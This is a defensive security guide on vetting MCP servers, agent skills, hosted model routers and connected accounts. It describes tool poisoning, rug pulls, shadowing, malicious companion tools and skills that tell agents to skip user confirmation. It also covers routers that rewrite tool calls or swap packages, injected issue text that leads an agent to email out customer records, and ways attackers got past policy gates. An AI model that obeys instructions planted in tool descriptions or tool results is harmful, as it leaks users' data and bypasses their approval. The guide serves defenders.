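Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for an instruction hidden in a tool's description. For example, a weather tool's description might end with an instruction to finish every answer with a rhyme. The user may see only the tool's name, but the model reads the whole description and may start rhyming.

In a rug pull, a tool changes after the user approves it. For example, a unit converter might have a plain description at first, but a week after approval its operator might add an instruction to answer in miles even when the user asks for kilometres.

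One tool can also influence how the model uses another, which researchers call shadowing. If a calendar tool's description contains an instruction to sign all emails "Captain", the agent may add that signature when it uses a separate email tool, even if it never calls the calendar tool.

The NSA describes a demonstration that combined these methods. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's description was harmless at installation but changed after the server's second use. The new description led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages from the trusted server without asking the user.

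### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, an npm package named `postmark-mcp`, let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, a developer copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as expected before version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

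Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. Anyone who checked Postmark's official documentation for the package could have rejected it while it was still harmless. Checking the developer's background would have helped less, because Koi found a real name and a profile full of legitimate projects.

A waiting period would probably have failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the release, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the malware a day later. A company that waited seven days before installing new releases could have installed the malicious version the day before the report.

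Limiting the server's outbound network destinations, as SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* suggests, would probably have failed too. The malware only added a recipient to each email, so the copies would have left through Postmark's own service, which the server had to reach anyway. Comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have revealed the new line of code. Sending a test email and checking Postmark's log for unexpected recipients would also have exposed the malware.

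Koi's estimate of the damage is weak. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and arrived at 300 organisations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week. Some downloads were probably automatic copies, so the number of affected organisations could be far below 300.

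### A malicious server and an honest client

A malicious server can also attack an honest program on the user's machine. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw that allows this, CVE-2025-6514, in `mcp-remote`, which connects applications that support only local MCP servers to remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and `mcp-remote` opens that address in a browser.

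Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not check the address safely, so a malicious server could send one written to make a Windows computer run the attacker's commands. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had limited control over them. JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. On the day JFrog published the flaw, CISA's assessment, recorded by GCVE (2025), showed no known exploitation.

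The attack happens during login, before the client receives any tool descriptions, so reviewing the tools would not have prevented it. A company should also review the connecting program and make the first connection to an unfamiliar server from a disposable machine. The company may not need a connecting program, since JFrog noted that several AI applications had begun to support remote servers directly.

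### Chord and the helpful extra tool

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) showed how a malicious tool can get between an agent and a legitimate tool by offering to help. One target was a financial news tool that needs a company's stock symbol, such as AAPL for Apple. The researchers added a tool that claimed to convert company names into symbols, and the agent called it first, even though the model could have supplied the symbols itself. Such a tool can record the request or return the wrong symbol. In one test, an agent looking for Netflix's share price received the symbol for Nike.

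Their program, Chord, automates this attack. It reads the target's description, writes a companion tool that seems useful just before or after the target, and gives an agent five tasks for each position. It then checks whether the companion can collect the target's data or alter the target's input or output.

Li and colleagues started with 281 tools from the repositories of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and tested the 66 they could run without paid accounts or complicated setup. Companion tools got the agent to call them alongside 50 of the 66 tested tools, collected data from 48 and altered data for 45. The study reports these results as 75%, 72% and 68%.

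These percentages count susceptible tools, not malicious ones, and a tool counted as susceptible if the attack succeeded once in five attempts. The attack requires someone to install the malicious companion first. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the researchers tried the same companions with two other models, the success rate for being called before the target fell from 75% to 58% with one and 26% with the other. Li and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they better understand how the tools relate, but three models are too few to establish this.

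Four existing defences did little in a test on ten targets, lowering the rate at which companion tools got in before the target from 78% to between 60% and 77%. Most such defences look for instructions that seem out of place, but a companion tool's description fits the task.

Reading the code may not reveal the attack either, because both frameworks let tools load their descriptions from a server at runtime. Searching for forceful wording produces false alarms, because legitimate tools also contain phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS". The most reliable response is to give an agent fewer tools and reject any that only check or reformat data for another tool.

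### How many are vulnerable, and how many malicious

A vulnerable server has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, while a malicious one contains deliberately added harmful behaviour. Most large studies of MCP servers measure vulnerability.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covered all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 of them, and the scanner flagged a serious weakness in 11.1%. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated the real figure at about 7.6%. Most of the affected servers accepted network connections without adequate access controls. Kraishan also cites Hasan and colleagues, who found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers in 2025. The similar percentages may be a coincidence because the two scanners checked for different things.

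Public vulnerability lists include only a small share of these weaknesses. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities among 119 official records in February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 among 116 records that month, and 53 after adding other advisories and issue reports. Kraishan's estimate implies that about 1,090 servers have serious weaknesses, so having no known vulnerabilities is weak evidence that a small MCP server is safe.

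Obvious tool poisoning seems rare, since Kraishan found no case in 14,353 servers. But the scanner could miss disguised instructions. It also read only public code, and a running server can send descriptions that its public code does not contain. Testing running servers would help, but many do not stay online for long. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) could no longer find 193 of 464 servers (42%) three days after confirming them.

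The evidence of malice is stronger for skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, the OpenClaw agent's registry, or roughly 20% of the skills there.

| Source | Sample | Method | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | Code scan, corrected by hand-checking | About 7.6% | Serious weaknesses |
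| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 MCP servers | Code analysis | 7.2% | General vulnerabilities |
| Li and colleagues | 66 framework tools | Automated attacks | 50 tools, or about 75% | Susceptibility to a malicious companion |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Confirmed behaviour | 157 skills, or 0.16% | Malicious skills |
| Cisco, cited by *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | Incident report | Over 800 skills, or about 20% | Malicious skills |

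The two rates for skills differ more than a hundredfold, partly because a few attackers can flood a young registry. The 20% rate implies that ClawHub had about 4,000 skills at the time. *After the Party* (2026) later counted 65,175 listings, of which 800 would be only 1.2%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills and concluded that most came from a few large campaigns. Of the 703, 607 (86%) asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an ordinary-looking task.

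### Scanners for skills and MCP servers

Koi writes that its product caught `postmark-mcp` as soon as the malicious version appeared. Even if that is right, one success doesn't show how often the product misses malware or raises false alarms. Studies that check scanners against human judgments are more informative, and the scanners perform poorly in them.

Kraishan checked 294 of the registry scanner's findings by hand, and 56% were real. That share ranged from 93% for unpinned dependencies to 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. A company could let the scanner block unpinned dependencies automatically, but a person should read the code before rejecting a server for command injection.

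*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested skill scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on instructions that weaken human oversight, such as telling an agent to proceed without confirmation. The best scanner setting had an F1 score of 0.36, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The scanners' underlying language model scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it directly about oversight instead of asking whether the skill was malicious. In most settings, 23% to 29% of the scanners' alarms were for instructions that strengthened oversight. The vendors designed the scanners to find malicious skills, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But a reviewer who relies on them could miss an instruction to skip approval, or reject a skill because it requires approval.

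Combining scanners doesn't solve the problem. *After the Party* compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. Rejecting every flagged skill would exclude 39% of the registry, while rejecting only those flagged by all three would exclude 0.7%. *Context Matters* (2026) treats such results as alerts, not proof that a skill is malicious, because there is no reliable list of malicious skills to check them against.

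*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that a scanner gave 11 skills a critical finding. Eight of them name a credential in their own header, and the library's maintainers say the scanner wrongly flags reading a skill's own key and calling its own service as theft. The maintainers have an interest in clearing their own work, but they also confirmed and fixed a problem that another rule found. Their advice to read a skill before trusting it is sound.

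### Adding an email server

Suppose the veterinary company's developers want their coding agent to email a clinic after fixing a fault the clinic reported. The company already has MCP servers for its issue tracker and customer database, and is considering adding one for email.

The developer starts from the email provider's documentation and follows its link to the package. Searching a registry by name is riskier, as the `postmark-mcp` case shows. NSA also warns that some MCP programs can mistake one tool for another with the same name from a different source.

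The developer reviews the server's code and maintainers in the same way as the gateway's. The developer also runs the server on a disposable machine and saves everything it sends to the model, including tool descriptions, argument names and general instructions. Li and colleagues found that an argument's name alone can make an agent supply private data. A tool that validates a city name, for example, should not have an argument for the user's home address. The developer should question any text that mentions another company's tools, discourages the agent from asking the user, or requires another installation.

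To vet a skill, the developer reads every file in its folder, including scripts, and reviews each prerequisite as a separate component. Refusing to install unreviewed prerequisites would have stopped 86% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, at least until attackers changed their method.

Next, the developer lists what each tool can read and change. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. So a reviewer can't assume that a tool only retrieves information.

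| Tool | What it can read | What it can change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search issues | Text written by clinics | Nothing | Allow |
| Comment on an issue | The issue | Adds a comment that the clinic can see | Ask the developer |
| Query the database | Customer records | Nothing, with a read-only account | Allow for booking tables only |
| Send an email | The message | Sends a message that nobody can recall | Ask the developer; allow only the 200 clinics' addresses |
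| Delete an email template | The template | Removes it for every user | Remove the tool |

Each tool may be acceptable alone, but the three servers together create a new risk. An outsider could put instructions in an issue telling the agent to read customer records and send them out with the email tool. If the servers offer ten tools between them, there are 90 ordered pairs, too many to test one by one. A more practical approach is to test every path that leads from outsiders' text through private data to a tool that can send that data elsewhere.

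For this test, the developer invents a pet owner and writes an issue that asks the reader to include that owner's phone number in the next email. The email tool sends only to a test mailbox. The developer then asks the agent to fix the reported fault and checks whether the phone number arrives in that mailbox.

One successful test is not enough, because a model can respond differently each time. If the attack works in 20% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in five tests is

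0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

and in 20 tests it is about 0.01. Even 20 clean results apply only to the wording and model that the developer tested. The company should therefore keep the database and email servers out of the same session. The agent can draft a message without customer data, and an ordinary program can add the clinic's address.

### What a digest of tool definitions covers

Once the review is complete, the developer stores a digest of the approved definitions. If `tools.json` contains the server's full list of tools, this command puts the list in a fixed order and computes its digest:

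```
jq -cS '.tools | sort_by(.name)' tools.json | sha256sum
```

The digest covers everything in the list, including each tool's name, description and arguments. The server's general instructions and any ready-made prompts need their own digests. A skill's digest should cover every file in its folder.

The connecting program has to compute the digest each time it receives the list, before the model sees it. If the digest differs from the approved one, the program blocks the server and shows the owner what changed. A check at installation alone would have missed the change in the WhatsApp demonstration. A company that sends its MCP traffic through a gateway could run the check there for all 12 developers, if the gateway supports it.

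A server's behaviour can change while the digest of its tool definitions stays the same. Koi reports that the hidden recipient was the only change in `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, so the digest would not have changed.

| Change | Digest of the definitions | Digest of the local package | Other ways to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence in a description | Changes | Changes if the text is in the package | Read the difference |
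| New code in a local server | Stays the same | Changes | Compare the releases |
| New code on a remote server | Stays the same | No package to check | Make test calls; check the connected service's log |
| Remote server moves to another host | Stays the same | No package to check | Compare the host's name with the approved one |
| Instruction inside a tool's result | Stays the same | Stays the same | Require approval before the agent sends or changes anything |

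If the supplier allows it, running a server locally is therefore safer, because the company can pin both the definitions and the code. Repeated test calls to a remote server give some reassurance, but the operator could treat test accounts differently from real ones.

Honest suppliers change their tools too. Postmark's official MCP server grew from 4 tools to 24 in about a year. Kraishan found that 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Half of those did so within a day. An owner who has to approve every small change, even a corrected typo, will soon stop reading them, so it helps to review all changes except urgent security fixes together once a month.

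### OWASP's guide and what the protocol checks

*A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from OWASP, which publishes free guidance on software security, covers tool poisoning and interference between tools. It recommends limited permissions, isolation, careful discovery of servers and human oversight. MCP and its official registry leave most of this work to the company using the servers.

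| OWASP's control | What the protocol or registry provides | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding genuine servers | A stable name and a version history, but no tool definitions | Confirm the publisher; store the definitions |
| Authentication and authorisation | A standard method, which NSA described as optional in May 2026 | Reject remote servers that handle private data without a login |
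| Isolation | No enforcement | Run local servers in containers with few permissions |
| Approval and governance | Advice that the protocol itself cannot enforce | Set rules in the agent or gateway; require approval of changes |
| Monitoring | Basic guidance on logs | Record each call, its arguments and its result |

Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide* notes that OWASP also advises server developers to sign their tool definitions, but the MCP specification provides no way to do so. A signature would show who approved a description, but it would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, whose developer could have signed every version.

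The registry also doesn't warn installed clients when a server moves. Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their registry name while changing to a different host, and thinks most of these moves were routine. But a takeover would look the same to a client, so a new host should require new approval. Servers that changed their description or destination without changing their identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. The changes may not cause the weaknesses, since poorly run projects could have more of both.

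### Curated catalogues and open registries

An open registry lets small developers publish useful tools, but it leaves the review to users. Half the servers in Kraishan's scan had at most one GitHub star, so probably few people had examined them. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many participants struggled to identify malicious MCP servers.

A curated catalogue can exclude impostors and abandoned projects, but its value depends on what the curators check. Li and colleagues took their 66 tools from the frameworks' official repositories, whose contribution guidelines they consider inadequate for security. Curators also tend to review one tool at a time, without knowing which other tools a company will combine it with.

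A catalogue that also hosts MCP servers adds another risk, because one flaw in the host can compromise many servers at once, however carefully each was chosen. SC Media describes a flaw in Smithery, which builds and hosts MCP servers, that could have exposed a token with broad control over more than 3,000 of them.

The NSA recommends running MCP servers locally where possible, applying the strictest available code review and listing approved servers in an internal registry. The veterinary company's registry can be a short file with one entry per server or skill, listing its digests, permitted tools, allowed combinations and owner. Developers can use public catalogues to find candidates, but the agent should connect only to servers in the company's file.

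## Vetting hosted routers and connected accounts

The veterinary company has a copy of its gateway software, so it can pin the gateway, compare the files with their source and run tests with decoys. With a hosted router, the company has only a web address. It cannot compute a digest of the running code or list its dependencies, and the operator can change that code between requests, as with a remote MCP server. A valid TLS certificate shows only that the connection reached the operator's domain. The router then decrypts the traffic and sends it to the model provider, or to another router that the company never chose.

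The company therefore has to test the service from outside, limit what it sends, and look for evidence behind the operator's promises.

### Nine routers that rewrote tool calls

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of malicious routers. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

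*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected connections, file changes and processes. They also let decoy credentials, including AWS keys and a cryptocurrency wallet key, pass through the routers.

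| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a decoy AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues report 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently by adding the wallet theft to the 17 AWS cases. The 17 is a minimum, because the researchers counted a router only if someone later used the key at AWS, so they would have missed any router that stored a copy of the key without using it.

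A changed command can be hard to spot. In the paper's example, `pip install requests` becomes `pip install reqeusts`, which installs a different package from the same trusted registry. A ten-request trial may not reveal the change either. One router behaved normally for its first 50 requests, and another changed tool calls only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval and the project used Rust or Go.

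These results are weak evidence of how often established suppliers misbehave. One paid router in 28 is 3.6%, but even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18%, and this sample was not random. Most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study left out enterprise services and did not test OpenRouter, a large commercial router. An established supplier has contracts and a reputation to lose, but its routers read the same plaintext, so an intruder or a dishonest employee could make the same changes.

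### A leaked key and forty decoy routers

An honest router can also expose its customers by buying access from a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaking an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. People used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

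They also set up poorly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and some became part of other people's routing chains. About 2 billion tokens passed through them, along with 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval. The developers had configured only the first router in the chain and could not see that their traffic reached a stranger's server.

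A hosted router may also run vulnerable software. In August, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-84377, that let any user with a valid key make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Only 12 employees have keys to the veterinary company's own gateway, whereas every customer of a public router has one, and none of those customers can check which version the operator runs.

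### Three defences on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the router or the provider. The first is a policy gate, a program that blocks commands unless their download addresses and packages are on an approved list. The second scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell commands. The third keeps a record of requests and responses for later investigation. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports the results:

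| Defence | Changed commands detected | Swapped packages detected | Attacks with a trigger detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The researchers generated all the test commands themselves, so the rates may not hold for real traffic. When they set the screening to allow only 1% false alarms, it detected 43.5% of changed commands and almost no swapped packages. Attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time, either by putting the malware on an approved domain or by first planting a script that a harmless-looking command later ran.

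The gate needs a list of packages as well as domains. Without the package list, it would let the misspelt package through, because the download still comes from PyPI.

### What coding agents executed

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues examined what happens after a changed tool call reaches an agent. They recorded normal sessions on three real software tasks, then replayed them through a router they controlled, inserting one malicious tool call into each replay and keeping everything else the same. They wrote 400 malicious calls and tried each one on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting.

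The router sometimes replaced the model's whole answer and sometimes added a malicious call to it. In the subtler versions, it also rewrote the explanation to fit the call. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls in any setting tested. Claude Code's planning mode failed because it relies on telling the model not to change anything, which doesn't stop a call the router inserts afterwards. Automatic reviews failed partly because the review requests went through the same router.

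The result applies to automatic operation. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves risky actions, so it doesn't show that approval is useless. Apart from the approval prompt, the developer would have little warning, because the malicious calls lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points in a test with four models.

An approved list of domains and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, compared with 100% in the earlier test. The two studies used different attacks: Liu and colleagues tested the gate on download commands and package installations, which such a list is designed to check. In the July study, 123 of the 400 calls wrote or edited a file, and many contained no address or package to compare. A company that adopts a gate should expect it to stop suspicious downloads but not bad code.

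Having a second model review each call, over a direct connection to its provider, stopped 39% to 64%. Between 9% and 53% of the calls these reviewers blocked were harmless.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested a quieter attack, in which a router adds a security flaw to otherwise working code. In a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour. For real bugs in Django, a web framework, 69.0% of runs failed a hidden security check. According to the paper's introduction, the public tests still passed in those cases, but in its results only 51.7% of runs passed them. If both rates cover the same runs, at least 20.7% passed the public tests but failed the security check. Passing tests therefore can't be taken as evidence that a router left the code alone.

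### Answers, tool permissions and bills

A router can also cheat its customers without attacking their machines, by substituting a cheaper model or overstating usage. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. All had English-language websites and accepted cards or PayPal, so they are closer to what the veterinary company might buy than the routers in the April study.

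For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times through each router and through the official service. The answers differed noticeably at seven of the ten cheaper routers and two of the others. With so few routers, chance could explain the gap between the groups (p = 0.07).

A difference doesn't prove that a router used another model, since added instructions or changed settings can also lower accuracy. Matching answers also prove little. When the researchers simulated a router that secretly used a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, for a quarter of the answers that should have come from Astra, their test detected the switch in only 4% of the simulations.

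They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 combinations of router and model, nine showed a difference both times, five only in the first round and two only in the second. One router that charged the official price matched Astra in the first round but scored 25 percentage points lower in the second, which a single test before signing up would have missed. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet.

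The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code and software installation. This doesn't contradict the April finding of nine malicious routers, because the two studies chose different routers and the November study ran no tools and sent no credentials. A router that attacks only autonomous coding sessions would not have attacked during the November study. Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls although the request had forbidden them. One router returned 24 of these calls, and there were none in the second round. The agent should therefore enforce its own tool permissions and not rely on the router to pass them on.

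Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three routers reported about 4,417. The routers may have added hidden instructions or reported more tokens than they used.

At the six routers where Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances, the charges exactly matched the reported usage. One of the six was also among the five routers with inflated counts, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. This inflated the bill less than the token count, because most of the extra tokens were billed at a low rate for stored text. On that router's bill for Astra, stored text accounted for 11 of the 40 cents. The veterinary company can repeat the check for inflated counts in minutes by sending the same request through the router and directly, then comparing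 the counts.

### Signed responses, attested routers and route records

No external test can prove that a router will pass on the next answer unchanged. Researchers have proposed several technical remedies, which differ mainly in whom the customer has to trust.

In the scheme of Luo and colleagues, called sign-c, the model provider signs the part of each answer that an agent executes:

1. The provider's side extracts the tool calls in order, with their names, arguments and identifiers, and the reason the model stopped.
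2. It computes a hash of this extract and another of the request, adds the session and turn numbers, and signs the result.
3. A small program on the developer's machine repeats the calculation and checks the signature before the agent receives the answer.

Signing the whole answer would cause false alarms, because honest routers reorder fields and change spacing. The local program also stores in advance which providers sign their answers, so a router can't bypass the check by deleting the signature. In tests with a popular open-source router, the scheme rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones.

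The signature doesn't cover the explanation that the developer reads, the token count, or code that an agent takes from ordinary text. It also can't protect secrets in a prompt. An optional encryption layer can hide the prompt from the router, but the provider must support it too.

AEGIS, from Xie and colleagues, needs nothing new from the provider. It handles the plaintext inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the program in the enclave. A program on the customer's machine sends nothing until this hash matches that of a version somebody has reviewed and rebuilt from source.

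The customer then has to trust the hardware maker and the review instead of the router's operator. The code is only 851 lines long, which one developer could realistically review. In a trial, the researchers planted ten flaws in it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. AEGIS adds about 6 milliseconds to a small request. But it forwards every request unchanged, so it cannot translate between providers' formats, and translation is one of the main reasons to use a gateway. The operator also still sees the size and timing of the traffic, and an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from them.

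Wang and Tian also use an enclave, but let it choose the provider under rules that the customer sets. A rule might require provider A first and allow provider B only if A times out. At the end, the enclave signs a record of the route, the complete answer, the usage that the provider reported and the expected charge. That charge is

(*r*ₙ × new input + *r*ₛ × stored input + *r*ₒ × output) ÷ 1,000,000,

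where each *r* is the agreed price per million tokens. This would expose a router that inflated the provider's count. The record arrives only after the answer is complete, however, so an agent that runs a tool call as soon as it appears acts before the check.

*AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that link each answer to its request and can record changes made by trusted routers. A customer could then tell a declared change, such as masking a name, from an undeclared one. The customer has to trust everyone whose signature the system accepts.

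| Remedy | The customer must trust | Can the router's operator read the traffic? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | The model provider and its signing key | Yes, without the encryption layer | Prototype |
| AEGIS | The enclave hardware, the code review and the provider | No, apart from size and timing | Prototype on AWS |
| Wang and Tian's route records | The enclave hardware, the approved program and the provider's usage report | No, apart from the details in the record and traffic patterns | Prototype; 30 live requests completed |
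| *AEX* | Every accepted signer | Yes, since it protects integrity, not secrecy | Prototype, tested on a simulated service |

The veterinary company cannot buy any of the four as a service. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. Some commercial gateways do offer attestation, and Xie and colleagues name OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala. They argue that these gateways run much more code in the enclave than their own design does, and that customers can verify the code only after sending their data. Xie and colleagues are judging rivals to their own design, but a customer can check both points in a product's documentation.

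Until providers sign their answers, connecting directly to them is the most dependable remedy. If the veterinary company wants to experiment with a hosted router, it should use invented data and a prepaid account with a small balance, run the agent in a container, and require approval before the agent runs commands. It should also ask the router's operator in writing whether they buy access from other routers.

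### Permissions for outside services

A connected account can expose company data even if none of the company's software uses a router. Suppose the veterinary company wants an AI assistant to read its support mailbox and draft replies. An employee signs in to the mail provider and clicks "Allow", and the provider gives the assistant's supplier two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox and often expires within an hour. The refresh token lets the supplier get new access tokens, sometimes for months, normally without the employee entering a password or second factor again.

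Each token has scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. An assistant that only drafts replies doesn't need permission to send or delete mail. But a scope often covers a whole mailbox, so the company also has to limit what the mailbox contains. If a mailbox receives 500 messages a month and keeps them for five years, the assistant can read 30,000 messages. Moving everything older than a month to an archive under a separate account reduces that to about 500.

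Short-lived access tokens help little if a thief can also steal the refresh token. The company should ask how the supplier stores refresh tokens, set an expiry date where the mail provider allows it, and restrict their use to the supplier's internet addresses if possible.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The 2025 theft from Salesloft shows that one supplier's tokens can expose many companies. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat service that answered visitors on company websites and passed their details to systems such as Salesforce, which stores sales and support records.

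According to findings by the security company Mandiant, which Salesloft later published, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. Google's threat researchers reported that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy data from Salesforce accounts, and that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

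The tokens were valid, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. Google found that the attacker searched the stolen records for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen support records and replaced them, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. The veterinary company should therefore search its support mailbox for passwords and keys before connecting anything to it.

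Okta, which sells sign-in software, reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce account but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Companies without that restriction depended on how quickly Salesloft noticed the theft.

The attacker deleted some traces of the searches, but the Salesforce logs survived. Customers should keep such logs themselves, since they record what a service read. A supplier's statement that it found no sign of misuse is weaker evidence, because the supplier may not have the relevant logs.

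### When a supplier and a security researcher disagree

The supplier of the mailbox assistant also depends on other companies' software, which an intruder could use to enter its systems. Suppose a security researcher announces that this has happened and that the intruder could access customers' messages.

The supplier might confirm the intrusion but say that it exposed only contact details. The researcher benefits from a dramatic finding and the supplier from a minor one, so the veterinary company should ask for the access logs or an outside investigator's report based on them. It should disconnect the assistant until it has either.

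Before connecting the mailbox, the company should also ask how the supplier protects its support and billing systems. Those systems hold customers' contact details, and a review of the AI service alone would not cover them.

### Conditions for the mailbox assistant

The veterinary company could approve the assistant on these terms:

| Subject | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes | Read mail and create drafts in the support mailbox; no sending, deleting or access to other mailboxes | The permission screen, and a failed attempt to open another mailbox |
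| Token lifetime | Access tokens last an hour; the company renews the connection every 90 days | The mail provider's settings |
| Revocation | An administrator can disconnect the assistant within ten minutes, without the supplier's help | A drill in which the assistant loses access |
| Subcontractors | A named list of everyone who receives message text, including model providers and any routers, with 30 days' notice of changes | The contract and the current list |
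| Retention | The supplier deletes message text after 30 days and when the contract ends | A written confirmation, and an auditor's report that covers the deletion process |
| Audit evidence | The company keeps its own record of each message the assistant opens, with the time and internet address | An export from the mail provider's log |

The subcontractor list often changes the decision. If the supplier sends messages through a hosted router, the router's operator can read them, even though the company never chose that operator. The company should then ask for a direct connection to the model provider or reject the assistant.

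Removing the assistant from an employee's screen may leave its tokens valid, so in the drill the administrator revokes the connection at the mail provider. The administrator then sends a test message and checks the log an hour later, after any remaining access token should have expired. If the assistant has opened the message, the revocation failed. The company can't recall text that the supplier has already copied, so it should run this drill with invented messages before connecting the real mailbox.
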